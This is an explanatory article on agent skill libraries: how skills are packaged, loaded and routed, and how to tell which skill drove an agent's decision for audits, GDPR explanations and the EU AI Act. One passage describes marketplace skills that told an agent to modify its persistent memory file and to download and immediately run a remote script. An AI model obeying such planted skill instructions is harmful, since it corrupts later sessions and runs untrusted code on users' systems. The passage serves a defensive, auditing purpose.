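# Skill Libraries for AI Agents and How to Tell Which Skill Was Behind a Decision

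## What is an agent skill, and what counts as using one?

An agent skill is a reusable package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent can load for a particular kind of task. One skill might explain how to fill in PDF forms, and another how a company formats its presentations. An agent's skill library is the set of all skills available to it in a given run.

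An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. It reads the task, takes an action such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and continues until it finishes. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies it with text, offers it tools and carries out the actions it requests. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. The context window holds everything the model can read at a given moment. Engineers measure its size in tokens, which are fragments of text, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. A skill stored on disk can affect a run only if the harness puts some of the skill's text into the context window or runs one of its scripts.

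### The skill folder

Much of the recent research assumes the Agent Skills format, which Anthropic developed. A skill in this format is a folder, and the only file it must contain is SKILL.md. That file opens with a short block of metadata that has two required fields, a name and a description. Under Agent Skills' *Specification*, the name can have up to 64 characters and must match the folder's name. The description can have up to 1,024 characters and should cover what the skill does and when to use it. "Helps with PDFs" is the specification's example of a poor description.

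The body follows the metadata and contains the instructions. The specification doesn't restrict what goes in it, but recommends step-by-step instructions, examples of inputs and outputs, and common edge cases. According to *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026), skills also commonly include guidance on checking the work, including which tests to run, what output to expect, and when to stop. The author can add folders alongside SKILL.md for scripts, reference documents, and assets such as templates or lookup tables. Anthropic's example PDF skill has a separate file on filling in forms and a Python script that extracts the form fields from a document.

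The description is the easiest part of a skill to underrate. In an experiment in *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026), agents saw only a skill's name and description and were not told to open it. They loaded one skill in 60 of 75 episodes. They loaded another, which the same optimisation method had produced from a different benchmark, in only 2 of 75, so its body could rarely affect the outcome, however good it was.

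### Progressive disclosure

The model reads a skill one part at a time, which is called progressive disclosure. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* compares a skill to a manual with a table of contents, chapters and an appendix.

1. At startup the harness puts the name and description of every skill in front of the model, usually in the system prompt, the standing text that precedes the conversation. This costs about 100 tokens per skill.
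2. When the agent judges a skill relevant, it opens SKILL.md and the whole body enters the context window. The specification recommends keeping the body under 5,000 tokens.
3. If the body refers to further files, the agent opens those it needs. Their cost depends on what it opens.

Anthropic's documentation gives the example of a request to extract the text of a PDF and summarise it. The agent sees the description of the PDF skill, reads its SKILL.md, and leaves the file on forms unopened because it concludes that the task doesn't involve filling in forms. The agent can also run a skill's script without reading it, in which case only the script's output enters the context. A skill's code can therefore affect a result even if the model never read that code.

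Twenty skills take up about 2,000 tokens as a list of metadata, but would take up to 100,000 if the harness loaded every body at the recommended maximum length. Anthropic tells users in its documentation that they can install many skills "without context penalty", which is true for dozens of skills but not for very large libraries. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) measured an average of 485,000 input tokens per run when the library held only the skills a task needed, and 1.95 million after they added 1,000 irrelevant ones. This is most likely because the model receives the list again at every step.

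When a long session fills the context window, many harnesses cut or summarise older messages. The Agent Skills guide for harness developers warns that this can remove a skill's instructions with no visible error, and advises developers to exempt them. A claim that an agent had loaded a skill should therefore specify when the instructions were in the context, because they may have been there when the agent read the documents but gone when it wrote its answer.

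### Tools, system prompts and subagents

A tool is a function that the model can call, such as a web search or a database query, and the harness typically shows the model how to call it from the start. A skill may contain nothing callable. As Liu and colleagues point out, it can consist entirely of background knowledge, constraints or examples, and the agent has to decide from the metadata alone whether to open it. Some harnesses connect the two by providing a tool that only opens skills.

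A skill differs from a standing system prompt in how it is delivered, since the same text can serve as either. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) puts its full set of behavioural rules into the system prompt because they apply to every coding task, which leaves the agent nothing to select. The paper still calls these rules skills. In this setup, it makes sense to ask whether the agent followed the rules, but not whether it picked the right skill.

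A subagent is a second run of a model, with its own context window, that does part of the main agent's job. Some harnesses run a skill inside a subagent, which reads the skill's instructions, does the work and returns a summary. The main agent uses that summary to decide, and the skill's text never enters its context.

### Where skill libraries come from

Libraries of reusable behaviour are older than language models. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh formalised "options" in 1999. An option is a course of action with its own rules for where it may start and when it ends, so a learner can treat "walk to the door" as one choice instead of fifty small movements. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, wrote its own skills as executable code and retrieved them when it needed them. Anthropic launched Agent Skills,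 which people write mostly in ordinary prose, in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. Willison (2025), in *Agent Skills*, called the specification "deliciously tiny" and also heavily under-specified. Other companies still adopted it quickly, and by April 2026 Agent Skills' *Client Showcase* listed 33 products, including OpenAI Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. One analysis that Liu and colleagues cite counted 2,179 public skills on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February.

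### Five meanings of "the agent used the skill"

In an invented example, a company's agent rules on expense claims and has three skills in its library: expense-policy, receipt-reading and fraud-check. An employee claims 480 euros for a hotel, and the agent rejects the claim because the receipt is more than 60 days old. The 60-day limit is in the expense-policy skill, but it is also in the staff handbook, which the harness had placed in the agent's context before the claim arrived.

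The employee asks why, and someone answers that the agent used the expense-policy skill. That answer could mean any of five things.

| Fact | What it means | In the expense case |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The agent could have opened the skill in this run | expense-policy is in the library and its description is in the system prompt |
| Selected | The agent, a user or a separate selection step picked the skill for this task | The agent's plan names expense-policy |
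| Loaded | The body of SKILL.md entered the context | The agent opens the file, and the 60-day limit is now in its context twice |
| Followed | The agent did what the body prescribes | The agent checks the receipt's date against the limit and rejects the claim |
| Made a difference | Without the skill, the result would have been different | Doubtful, because the handbook contains the same limit |

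A skill's folder can be on the disk without the skill being available to the agent, so even availability has to be checked. The harness may leave a skill out because a user switched it off or lacks permission, or because another skill of the same name takes precedence. An agent may also fail to use a skill that is available. Liu and colleagues describe a run in which the model MiniMax M2.5 had to build a chart with D3, a JavaScript library for graphics. The skill it needed, d3-visualization, was in the library, and the prompt told the agent to consider skills before it started. The agent planned for the input files, the output folder and the download of D3, but included no skills in the plan. It never opened d3-visualization, and the run failed.

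An agent can select a skill without loading it. In another of their runs, the model GLM-5 was working on a cruise-control simulation and wrote that it would first load the relevant skills, which it listed as pid-controller, vehicle-dynamics and simulation-metrics. It opened only pid-controller. An auditor who relied on the plan would count the other two skills as used, even though the agent never read their instructions.

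The overview on the Agent Skills site calls the last stage of skill use "execution" and describes it as the agent following the instructions, but agents often follow them only in part. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on 177 tasks by the weighted share of a skill's prescribed steps that they carried out. Among runs in which the agent had opened the right skill, the best average for any combination of model and harness was 0.638. Following a skill is therefore usually a matter of degree, and an agent can follow most of a skill's instructions but skip the one that matters for the claim at hand. Agents also often fail to follow standing instructions, which need no loading decision. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined 2,053 instructions from the context files that developers write for coding agents. For 37.3% of them, the agents did not comply in any of the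 code changes to which the instruction applied.

Saying that an agent "followed" a skill can also mislead, because the agent may do exactly what the skill prescribes without having read it. The instruction may be common sense or appear elsewhere. The expense agent could have rejected the hotel claim based on the handbook alone, and its action would still have matched the text of expense-policy perfectly. Han and colleagues guard against this in their benchmark by discarding every requirement that a strong model meets from the task description alone. An ordinary company doesn't screen its skills this way, so they will contain many rules that the agent would have complied with anyway.

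Telling whether a skill made a difference requires knowing what the agent would have done without it. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) approximates this by running each task twice, once with access to skills and once without. The agent can be right both times, wrong both times, right only with skills, or wrong only with skills. In the first two cases, access to skills did not change whether the answer was correct, even if the agent read a skill and followed it exactly. A skill is also not necessarily the cause when a run fails with it loaded. Dong and colleagues note that the failure could equally reflect the agent's limits, a fault in the environment, or ordinary variation between runs.

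A claim that a skill made a difference also has to specify which outcome it affected. Dong and colleagues collected 182 cases in which an agent succeeded both in the run under audit and in a comparison run with no skill or a similar one, but used more tokens and more time in the audited run, with at least one of the two more than doubled. In those cases the skill changed how many tokens and how much time the agent used, but not whether it succeeded. In the expense case, one would have to specify whether the question concerns the rejection, the reason given for it, or perhaps the wording of the letter. The skill could be decisive for the wording but irrelevant to the rejection.

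The fifth fact also doesn't always depend on the ones before it. When Liu and colleagues replaced the names and descriptions of irrelevant skills with placeholders, agents opened the relevant skills far more often. The original descriptions had been changing the agents' behaviour even though the agents almost never loaded those skills. Similarly, the expense agent might never open fraud-check, but seeing its description in the system prompt could still make the agent stricter about an old receipt.

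## Why does it matter which skill was used?

A company that knows which skill was behind a decision can correct faulty instructions, find other people harmed by them, give the affected person a truthful reason, and work out who is responsible for the mistake. A list of the runs that loaded the skill is usually enough to start looking for other affected decisions, but fixing the problem requires knowing what caused the mistake.

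### Repairing the instruction and finding other decisions

Suppose the finance department in the expense example had extended the limit for receipts from 60 days to 90 shortly before the hotel claim came in. The receipt was 70 days old, so the agent should have approved the claim. Someone in IT hears that "the agent used the expense-policy skill", opens SKILL.md and changes 60 to 90. But the handbook still contains the old limit, and the harness puts the handbook in the agent's context. On the next claim the agent will read two contradictory limits, and it may well reject that claim too.

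The fault could also lie outside any text the agent was given. If both documents had contained the 90-day limit and the agent had miscounted the days, editing them would not fix the error. The company would have to give the agent a script for calculating dates, or change the model.

Other employees will have lost money to the old limit too. The best way to find them is to pull every rejected claim with a receipt between 61 and 90 days old, which requires no record of skills. The company could instead list every run since the policy change in which expense-policy entered the context, and then check the rejections. But that list would include many runs that turn out to be fine, and it would miss any run in which the agent relied on the handbook alone. Searching the claims works only because the error leaves a pattern in the claims data. If the skill had told the agent to be strict with untidy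 receipts, no database field would identify the affected claims, and the record of which runs loaded the skill would be the best place to start.

A skill can affect runs that never load it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, report a security scan of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant with a skills marketplace. One skill instructed the agent to modify MEMORY.md, a file that influences the agent's behaviour in later sessions. A company that found such a skill in its library would also have to check the later runs that read the altered file. Another skill contained a command that downloads a script from the internet and runs it immediately. A copy of that skill's text wouldn't show what code the agent had run, because whoever controls the download address can replace the script.

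### Explaining the rejection to the employee

The employee needs a true reason for the rejection that helps them decide whether to contest it. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision about them is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects.

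The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which didn't fit the refusal. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the Austrian court confirmed that the score she received differed from the assessment behind the refusal, the agency would also have to explain the difference.

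A company that relies on a skill's text can make the same mistake. It sees in the log that the agent loaded expense-policy, so it paraphrases that skill in a letter to the employee. The letter describes the procedure the company had on file, but the agent may have decided on some other basis.

The employee doesn't need the skill's name or the full trace. The Court ruled out both a bare algorithm and a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that telling people how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. In the expense case, the company could write that it rejected the claim because the receipt was 70 days old, and that it would have paid for one no older than 60 days. That is more useful to the employee than a file name, and it reveals the outdated limit. But the company can vouch for this explanation only if it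 knows that the receipt's age decided the claim, which requires more evidence than a record that the skill was loaded.

The GDPR right depends on the kind of decision and its effects, so it covers agents without mentioning them. The expense agent rejects claims with no human involved, and refusing 480 euros that the employer may owe arguably has a legal effect. If a manager examined each claim and the agent only made suggestions, the right would probably not apply. It may still apply if the manager approves whatever the agent recommends. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the 2025 ruling builds on an earlier judgment called SCHUFA. In that judgment, the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision in its own right where a third party draws strongly on it.

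Dun & Bradstreet also argued that trade secrets excused it from saying more. A firm that sold the company its fraud-check skill could object similarly, since claimants who know the rules can get around them. The Court held that the company must give the allegedly secret material to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also held that EU law doesn't allow an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access wherever it would compromise a trade secret. Secrecy can therefore limit what the employee may read, but it doesn't justify keeping no record, because the authority would then have nothing to examine.

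### Dividing responsibility

At least five parties contributed to the hotel decision: the skill's author, the person who installed it, the company that deployed the agent, the model's developer, and the employee who submitted the claim. The table matches some possible faults with the party best placed to prevent each one, though a different party may be legally liable.

| What went wrong | Who should answer first | What would show it |
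|---|---|---|
| The author wrote 60 days although the policy had always been 90 | Skill author | The skill's text at the time of the run, compared with the policy |
| The skill was correct for another subsidiary, and someone added it to this agent's library | Installer | Who installed the skill, when, and for which agent |
| The company changed its policy but left the skill as it was, and nobody reviewed rejections | Deploying company | The date of the policy change and the records of any review |
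| The texts were correct, but the agent miscounted the days | Model developer, along with the company that chose the model for this job | The texts in the context and the agent's calculation |
| The employee entered the wrong date | User | The claim as submitted |

Knowing the skill's name helps with the first three rows, but it is never enough by itself. For example, if the author had published expense-policy as a template and warned users to insert their own limits, the text would be the same, but the installer would bear more responsibility.

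The employee's lawyer could argue that the company owes the money whichever skill ran, because it chose to let an agent decide claims. Between the company and the employee, that is mostly right. The GDPR puts its duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. In the Austrian case the outside agency had the duty to explain, but it had processed the customer's data and calculated the score itself. A skill's author usually supplies only text and never sees the claim. Knowing which skill ran therefore changes little about what the employee can demand, but it matters for what the company does afterwards, such as trying to recover its costs from a supplier or warning others who installed the same skill.

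People can also wrongly blame a named skill, because a run can fail for reasons unrelated to the skill that the agent loaded. If investigators conclude that the expense-policy skill caused a failure, which is convenient for everyone except the skill's author, they may never ask why the model miscounted or why nobody reviewed the rejections. The best protection is to record the model version, the other texts in the context and any human approvals alongside the skill, and to report only that the agent loaded the skill unless someone has established that it caused the failure.

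*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are inadequate for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation, or problems with how people exercise oversight. If so, a company that only added a skill field to a technical log would still lack the evidence that might clear the skill's author.

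### What *Auditable Agents* asks for

Nian and colleagues set out what a record must contain before anyone can assign responsibility from it. Their example is an office agent that reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't have. They define accountability as the ability to determine whether the agent complied with policy and who was responsible, and auditability as the property of a system that makes this possible. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without being auditable. An auditor's verdict needs five kinds of evidence:

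- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that a database call took place, without the query or the result, isn't enough.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it shows the circumstances, including retries, fallbacks and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** it contains what an auditor needs to decide whether the action complied with a rule.
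- **Responsibility attribution:** it shows the chain of people and components behind the action.
- **Evidence integrity:** something protects it against later alteration, such as digital signatures.

On policy checkability, the paper proves that if a field needed to check a rule is missing from all the relevant entries, nobody can tell from the record whether the agent complied. Suppose the company requires its agents to read expense-policy before they reject a claim. If its logs record neither skills nor the files that agents open, an auditor can't tell whether the agent complied in the hotel case, even with a million entries.

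The framework covers skills as part of responsibility attribution. Nian and colleagues describe a typical chain as user, agent, skill, tool and service. They start from the component that carried out the action and count how many links an auditor can recover before the first gap. If the agent entered the hotel rejection through a claims tool, the chain traced backwards is claims tool, expense-policy skill, agent, employee. If the log records everything except the skill, the recovered length is one out of four, because the count stops at the missing link. The paper's main measure, attribution completeness, is the share of relevant actions for which the whole chain can be recovered, so this action would count as a failure.

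The measure is strict about skills, but the chain is an awkward model of a skill written in prose. The agent reads the text and then calls the tool itself, so the call doesn't pass through the skill, and the text may not have influenced it. The chain also runs back to whoever started the task and leaves out whoever wrote or installed the skill, so an auditor would need other records to trace the skill to them.

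The paper proposes an Auditability Card, a one-page disclosure with six questions. The first five ask which actions the system records, which phases of a run it covers, which policies an auditor can check mechanically, how much of the responsibility chain is available, and what protects the record. The sixth asks what happens when logs are missing or detached from the output. The paper recommends including the card in research papers and benchmarks, and recommends that skill marketplaces require comparable information before they publish a skill. Its sample card describes Aegis, a firewall from the same research group that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. Aegis records each call with its arguments, output, time and policy decision, and signs the records. It captures the immediate executor and the session, but only part of the earlier chain, where the skill would appear.

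One of the paper's six open problems is to define the minimal provenance record that a skill must carry, when an agent selects it during a run, so that auditors can later attribute responsibility. The paper suggests a signature, a version, a permission scope and an auditability card. All four describe the skill itself, so they could show the expense company who signed expense-policy and what the skill had permission to do, but not whether the agent loaded it for the hotel claim. To establish that, auditors would also need an entry in the record of the run.

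Companies may object to the cost of keeping such records. In the paper's tests, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call over 1,000 calls, which is negligible when a model takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. But that figure comes from the researchers' own tool and measures only delay, not the cost of storage, of people's time to review suspended calls, or of recording skills. Recording skills should add little expense, because an entry with the skill's name, a short code that identifies its exact text, and the time it was loaded takes up a few hundred bytes.

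Privacy is the more serious objection. A full trace of an expense claim can include hotel bills, travel dates and perhaps medical costs. Even a list of skills can be sensitive, since an entry for fraud-check may mark an employee as a suspect. The paper recommends selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, but states that it hasn't established which of these preserve enough detail for an audit. The company could keep the skill lists for years and delete the full traces after some months. It could still find the runs that loaded a faulty skill, but not check whether the agent had followed that skill.

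### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own rules on logs and explanations, and the main ones apply only to high-risk systems. The Act does not treat agents as a separate category, so whether an agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only checks receipts against a deadline is probably not high-risk. One that evaluates employees' behaviour comes closer to being high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers, so the fraud-check skill might affect how the agent is classified.

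The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed the logging duties. The table shows the current position.

| Article | Who it concerns | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
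| 19 | Providers | They keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system | They keep the logs under their control for at least six months | The same dates |
| 86 | Deployers | On request, they explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | 2 August 2026 on paper |

A company that builds its own agent and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. If it instead rents an agent from a vendor that holds all the logs, the six-month duty in Article 26(6) may require it to keep little, because the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page limits the duty to logs "under their control". Data protection law can also override the duty. According to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies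 have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most Annex III systems, if those decisions significantly affect the person. It therefore applies even when a human makes the final decision. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right. The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 still holds. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't start until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

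None of these provisions requires a record of which skill was used, though Article 12 comes closest to specifying what logs must contain. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, only certain biometric systems have a mandatory list of log contents: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Logs for all other high-risk systems must record events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system in use, which could include the skills it ran. If an agent that ranks job applicants uses a skill library that changes every week, a new skill may alter its rankings as much as a new model would, and a provider that can't tell which skills ran will struggle to trace the cause. But Article 12 requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a provider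 could argue that inputs, outputs and model versions are enough. Technical standards may eventually settle whether skills must be logged, but the Omnibus cites their late arrival as one reason for the postponement.

Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It isn't clear whether a new skill counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, a private company could replace every skill in an old agent's library and still have no duty under the Act to log any of them.

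## How does an agent choose a skill from a library?

A skill can start in four ways: a user calls it by name, the agent decides to open it, another skill directs the agent to it, or a setting applies it on every turn. If an employee asks why the company's agent used expense-policy, the answer may be that an administrator had switched it on for every message.

*Skills*, the agent documentation from the database company ClickHouse, describes three of these routes. Users can press the dollar key and pick a skill from a menu, which adds the skill's content to the next turn. The agent can also pick a skill from its description. If a skill's `always-apply` setting is true, the harness includes it in every turn, so nobody selects it for the task at hand. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users pick a skill by typing a slash and its name. The `disable-model-invocation` setting stops the model from starting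 a skill by itself, so a call to a skill with this setting indicates that a person started it.

Cases where one skill starts another are harder to spot. The expense-policy skill might end with an instruction to use fraud-check for any claim above 400 euros. The agent would then open fraud-check itself, and the trace would show two ordinary calls. Someone would have to read expense-policy to learn why the second one happened. Instructions from the harness can also lead to a call that looks like the agent's own choice. For example, if a project has its own skill named verify, Claude Code normally tells the model to run it before each commit, the step that saves a set of code changes.

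### Choosing while doing the task

Claude Code and Codex leave most of these decisions to the agent. Liu and colleagues call this implicit routing, because the agent picks skills from their descriptions as it works, without a separate selection step. At each step it can open a skill, just as it can read a file or run a command.

The model chooses a skill in the same computation that produces its next action, so anything in the context can influence the choice. In the expense case, the context holds the staff handbook, the hotel claim and the descriptions of three skills. The agent might write that it will check the receipt's date against the policy, and then open expense-policy. The trace then contains a call with the skill's name and a time, and perhaps the agent's sentence about checking the date. It contains nothing about fraud-check, which the agent may have considered and rejected, or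 overlooked. If the agent had relied on the handbook and opened no skill, the trace would contain no skill call and would look the same as if the agent had overlooked expense-policy.

The list of candidates can also change. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex limits the list to 2% of the context window and trims the rest. In Claude Code, skills stored in a subfolder below the starting directory join the list only once the model reads or edits a file in that subfolder. To find out which skills were available, an investigator needs the list as it stood when the agent chose, which the final call doesn't include.

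### Choosing before the task starts

Under explicit routing, a separate step picks a few skills, and the harness shows the agent only those. The agent still has to open a skill before it can use the instructions. An explanation of the decision therefore has to account for both the routing step's choice and the agent's, which can leave very different evidence.

The cheapest method is retrieval by embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The harness computes a vector for each skill in advance. When a task arrives, it computes one for the task and scores every skill by cosine similarity:

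similarity(task, skill) = (task vector · skill vector) / (length of task vector × length of skill vector)

A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The harness sorts the skills by score and passes on the top few. Liu and colleagues used the top five in their experiments.

Suppose the expense company's library has grown to 400 skills. The retriever compares the hotel claim with all of them and produces this ranking (the scores are invented):

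| Rank | Skill | Score | Shown to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | travel-booking | 0.71 | Yes |
| 2 | receipt-reading | 0.69 | Yes |
| 3 | hotel-invoices | 0.66 | Yes |
| 4 | expense-policy | 0.64 | Yes |
| 5 | vat-refunds | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | fraud-check | 0.60 | No |

If the harness saves this list, an investigator can see that fraud-check fell 0.01 short of the top five and that the agent never saw its description. With implicit routing, the only record may be the final call, so the absence of fraud-check could have several explanations. The ranking is also easy to check, because the same embedding model should give practically the same scores for the same texts. But the scores measure only how closely the texts resemble each other. The agent still chooses among the top five by implicit routing, so the scores don't explain why it opened expense-policy and not travel-booking.

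A skill can resemble a task without being useful for it. A task about claiming for a hotel stay resembles a skill for booking hotels, although the agent has nothing to book. Many systems therefore add a reranker, a second model that reads the task together with each shortlisted skill and reorders the shortlist. Reranking is more accurate than matching by resemblance, but too slow for a whole library. *SkillRouter* (2026) combines matching and reranking in a pipeline with 1.2 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On a benchmark with about 80,000 candidate skills, many of them overlapping, it ranked a correct skill first for 74.0% of tasks.

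The same work found that retrieval and reranking systems lost 37 to 44 percentage points of accuracy without access to the skills' bodies. An agent under implicit routing also has to choose without seeing them, although a large model can probably infer more from a short description than a small retriever can. A router trained on skills doesn't always transfer to new libraries. When Chen and colleagues tried SkillRouter's embedding model on a library made mostly of procedural web pages, it did worse than BM25, an old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query.

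Skills that are each relevant to a task can still be incompatible. If the library has one expense policy for Germany and another for Austria, both will score well on the hotel claim, and an agent that loads both will read two different limits. *Skill Is Not Document* (2026) trains its reranker to judge both whether each skill is relevant and whether the selected skills are compatible for the task. Training on examples of skills to reject helped the reranker but not the embedding model, which processes the task and the skill separately.

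A language model can also select the skills. In preselection, it reads the task and the full list of descriptions and returns the names of up to five skills. In tests by Liu and colleagues with 1,000 irrelevant skills in the library, this step used 36,000 input tokens but cut the average total for a run from almost two million tokens to 547,000. It also added a median delay of 19 seconds. The prompt asked only for names, so the log records which skills the model picked but no scores or reasons. A developer could ask for reasons, but this would use more tokens, and the stated reasons might not be the real ones.

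With 10,000 added skills, the full list became too long for this method, so Liu and colleagues used a hybrid. A model writes several search queries for different parts of the task, the retriever finds candidates for each query, and a model makes the final choice. The hybrid selected 72.2% of the relevant skills, compared with 62.0% for embedding retrieval alone. It also leaves a fuller record, since the harness can save the queries, the candidates for each query and the names of the selected skills.

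All these methods choose skills before the work begins, which is a weakness. If the agent discovers halfway through the hotel claim that the receipt is in Hungarian, it can't use a translation skill that the selector left out unless the harness lets it search again.

### GAVEL: reading the choice from the agent's own model

A separate retriever understands tasks less well than the agent's own model, but a long list of skills in the context distracts that model. GAVEL, the system in *The Router Within*, tries to avoid both problems by using the agent's model to rank skills outside the agent's context, without changing the model's weights.

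The method relies on hidden states, the lists of numbers that a language model computes for each token at each of its layers. GAVEL works in four steps:

1. **Installation.** The model reads each new skill once, including its body. GAVEL takes the hidden states from a layer about 70% of the way through the model, converts them into vectors with a small trained map, and discards near-duplicates.
2. **Glance.** As the agent works, GAVEL takes hidden states for the task from the same layer and converts them with a second trained map. It compares each task token with every stored skill vector. Each token then votes only for the skills it matches best, up to ten in a large library, so that a few telling words don't drown among many vague ones.
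3. **Verdict.** The model reads each of the top candidates in full, about nine on average, followed by the task. GAVEL records how well the skill's text helps the model predict the words of the task, and how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" when asked whether the skill provides what the task needs.
4. **Selection.** GAVEL adds the scores and loads the skill with the highest total.

A skill's total score is S = g + αL + γV, where g is the score from the glance, L is the average log-probability of the task's words given the skill, and V is the log-odds of "yes" over "no". The weights α and γ put the three terms on a common scale. A very low value on any one term can give a skill a low total even if it scores well on the other two.

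Chen and colleagues built GAVEL on Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on three benchmarks with libraries of 6,660 to about 78,000 skills. GAVEL picked a suitable skill more often than the strongest competing pipeline on all three, by 13.4 percentage points on one and by 1.3 to 3.8 on the others. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged which skills were suitable, because the benchmarks' answer keys omit many skills that would also work. On 372 simulated runs in which the need for a skill arose partway through, GAVEL's lead was 8.6 to 21.9 points, depending on the scenario.

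GAVEL was also tested in a working agent on Skill-Use, the benchmark by Han and colleagues. The same Qwen model loaded the correct skill in 1.1% of tasks when it had to choose from descriptions, and in 90.9% with GAVEL. An ordinary pipeline of embedding model and reranker reached 89.7%, about two fewer tasks out of 177, so most of the improvement came from taking the decision away from a model that hardly ever opened skills. GAVEL's clearer advantage in this test is that it loads nothing if V is below zero for the winning skill, whereas the pipelines loaded a skill in every run.

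A harness with GAVEL could save a score for every skill in the library and two further scores for each finalist. These scores come from the model that does the task, but they only explain why a skill entered the context, not how the agent used it in its decision. The method also needs access to hidden states, which a company that rents a closed model over the internet normally doesn't have.

### SkillDAG: searching a graph of skills

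A ranked list treats skills as unrelated documents, so it can include the best match but omit another skill that the match depends on. *SkillDAG* (Bai, Wan and colleagues, 2026) stores the relations between skills in a graph that the agent can search while it works. The graph has five types of link: one skill depends on another, is a specialised version of it, works well with it, duplicates it, or conflicts with it.

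A search returns three lists. The first contains the skills whose embeddings best match the query, the second contains skills linked to those matches, and the third contains skills that conflict with them. For the hotel claim, the first list might include fraud-check. The second could include receipt-reading, because fraud-check needs the receipt's data, and the third could show that the German and Austrian policies shouldn't be loaded together. The agent reads the lists and chooses which skills to open.

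The agent can also edit the graph. If two skills interfere during a task, the agent can propose a conflict link, check the existing links between them, and commit the change with a written reason and the supporting trace. The system checks that the change doesn't create circular dependencies or contradict another link. No person approves the change, and a single run is enough to justify it.

Bai and colleagues tested SkillDAG on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, with 140 tasks and a library of 37 skills. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 completed 67.1% of the tasks with SkillDAG and 52.9% with Graph of Skills, an earlier system that picks a bundle of skills for the agent. With the stronger gpt-5.2-codex, both systems reached 93.6%.

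The links between skills seem to have contributed little of that gain, and letting the agent search for itself probably mattered more. MiniMax completed 74 tasks with Graph of Skills and 87 with a version of SkillDAG that returned only the embedding matches. Adding the links raised the count to 89, and letting the agent edit them raised it to 94. The gain of two tasks out of 140 from adding the links is too small to credit to them with any confidence, since the full system's score varied between 93 and 95 when the researchers changed the order of the tasks.

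Each search leaves a record that an investigator can use. It contains the query, three lists and the skills the agent opened afterwards, so it shows some of the alternatives the agent turned down, though it may not include the agent's reasons. Because agents keep changing the graph, repeating an old search today could give different results. An investigator can restore the earlier state from SkillDAG's edit history, which agents can add to but not overwrite.

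### Skills that fire on a condition

A written skill works only if the agent opens it and then follows it. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) replaces the text with small programs. Each program in its system, HASP, has two functions. `should_activate` checks whether the program applies to the current situation, and `intervene` changes what happens next.

At each step, the agent proposes an action. Before carrying it out, the harness retrieves the programs that might be relevant and runs their checks. If none applies, the action goes ahead. If one does, it replaces the action or adds a warning to the context. In the expense case, a program could apply whenever the agent proposes to reject a claim without having run the script that calculates the receipt's age, and replace the rejection with a call to that script.

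The agent doesn't choose such a skill and can't ignore a replaced action. Code makes the decision, so anyone can read the condition and test whether it held. HASP records the action that the agent proposed, the action after the intervention, any text added to the context, and the programs that fired. No other method described here records what the agent was about to do before the skill intervened. This record is good evidence that the skill affected one step, but it doesn't show whether the final outcome changed, because the agent might have corrected itself a step later without the skill.

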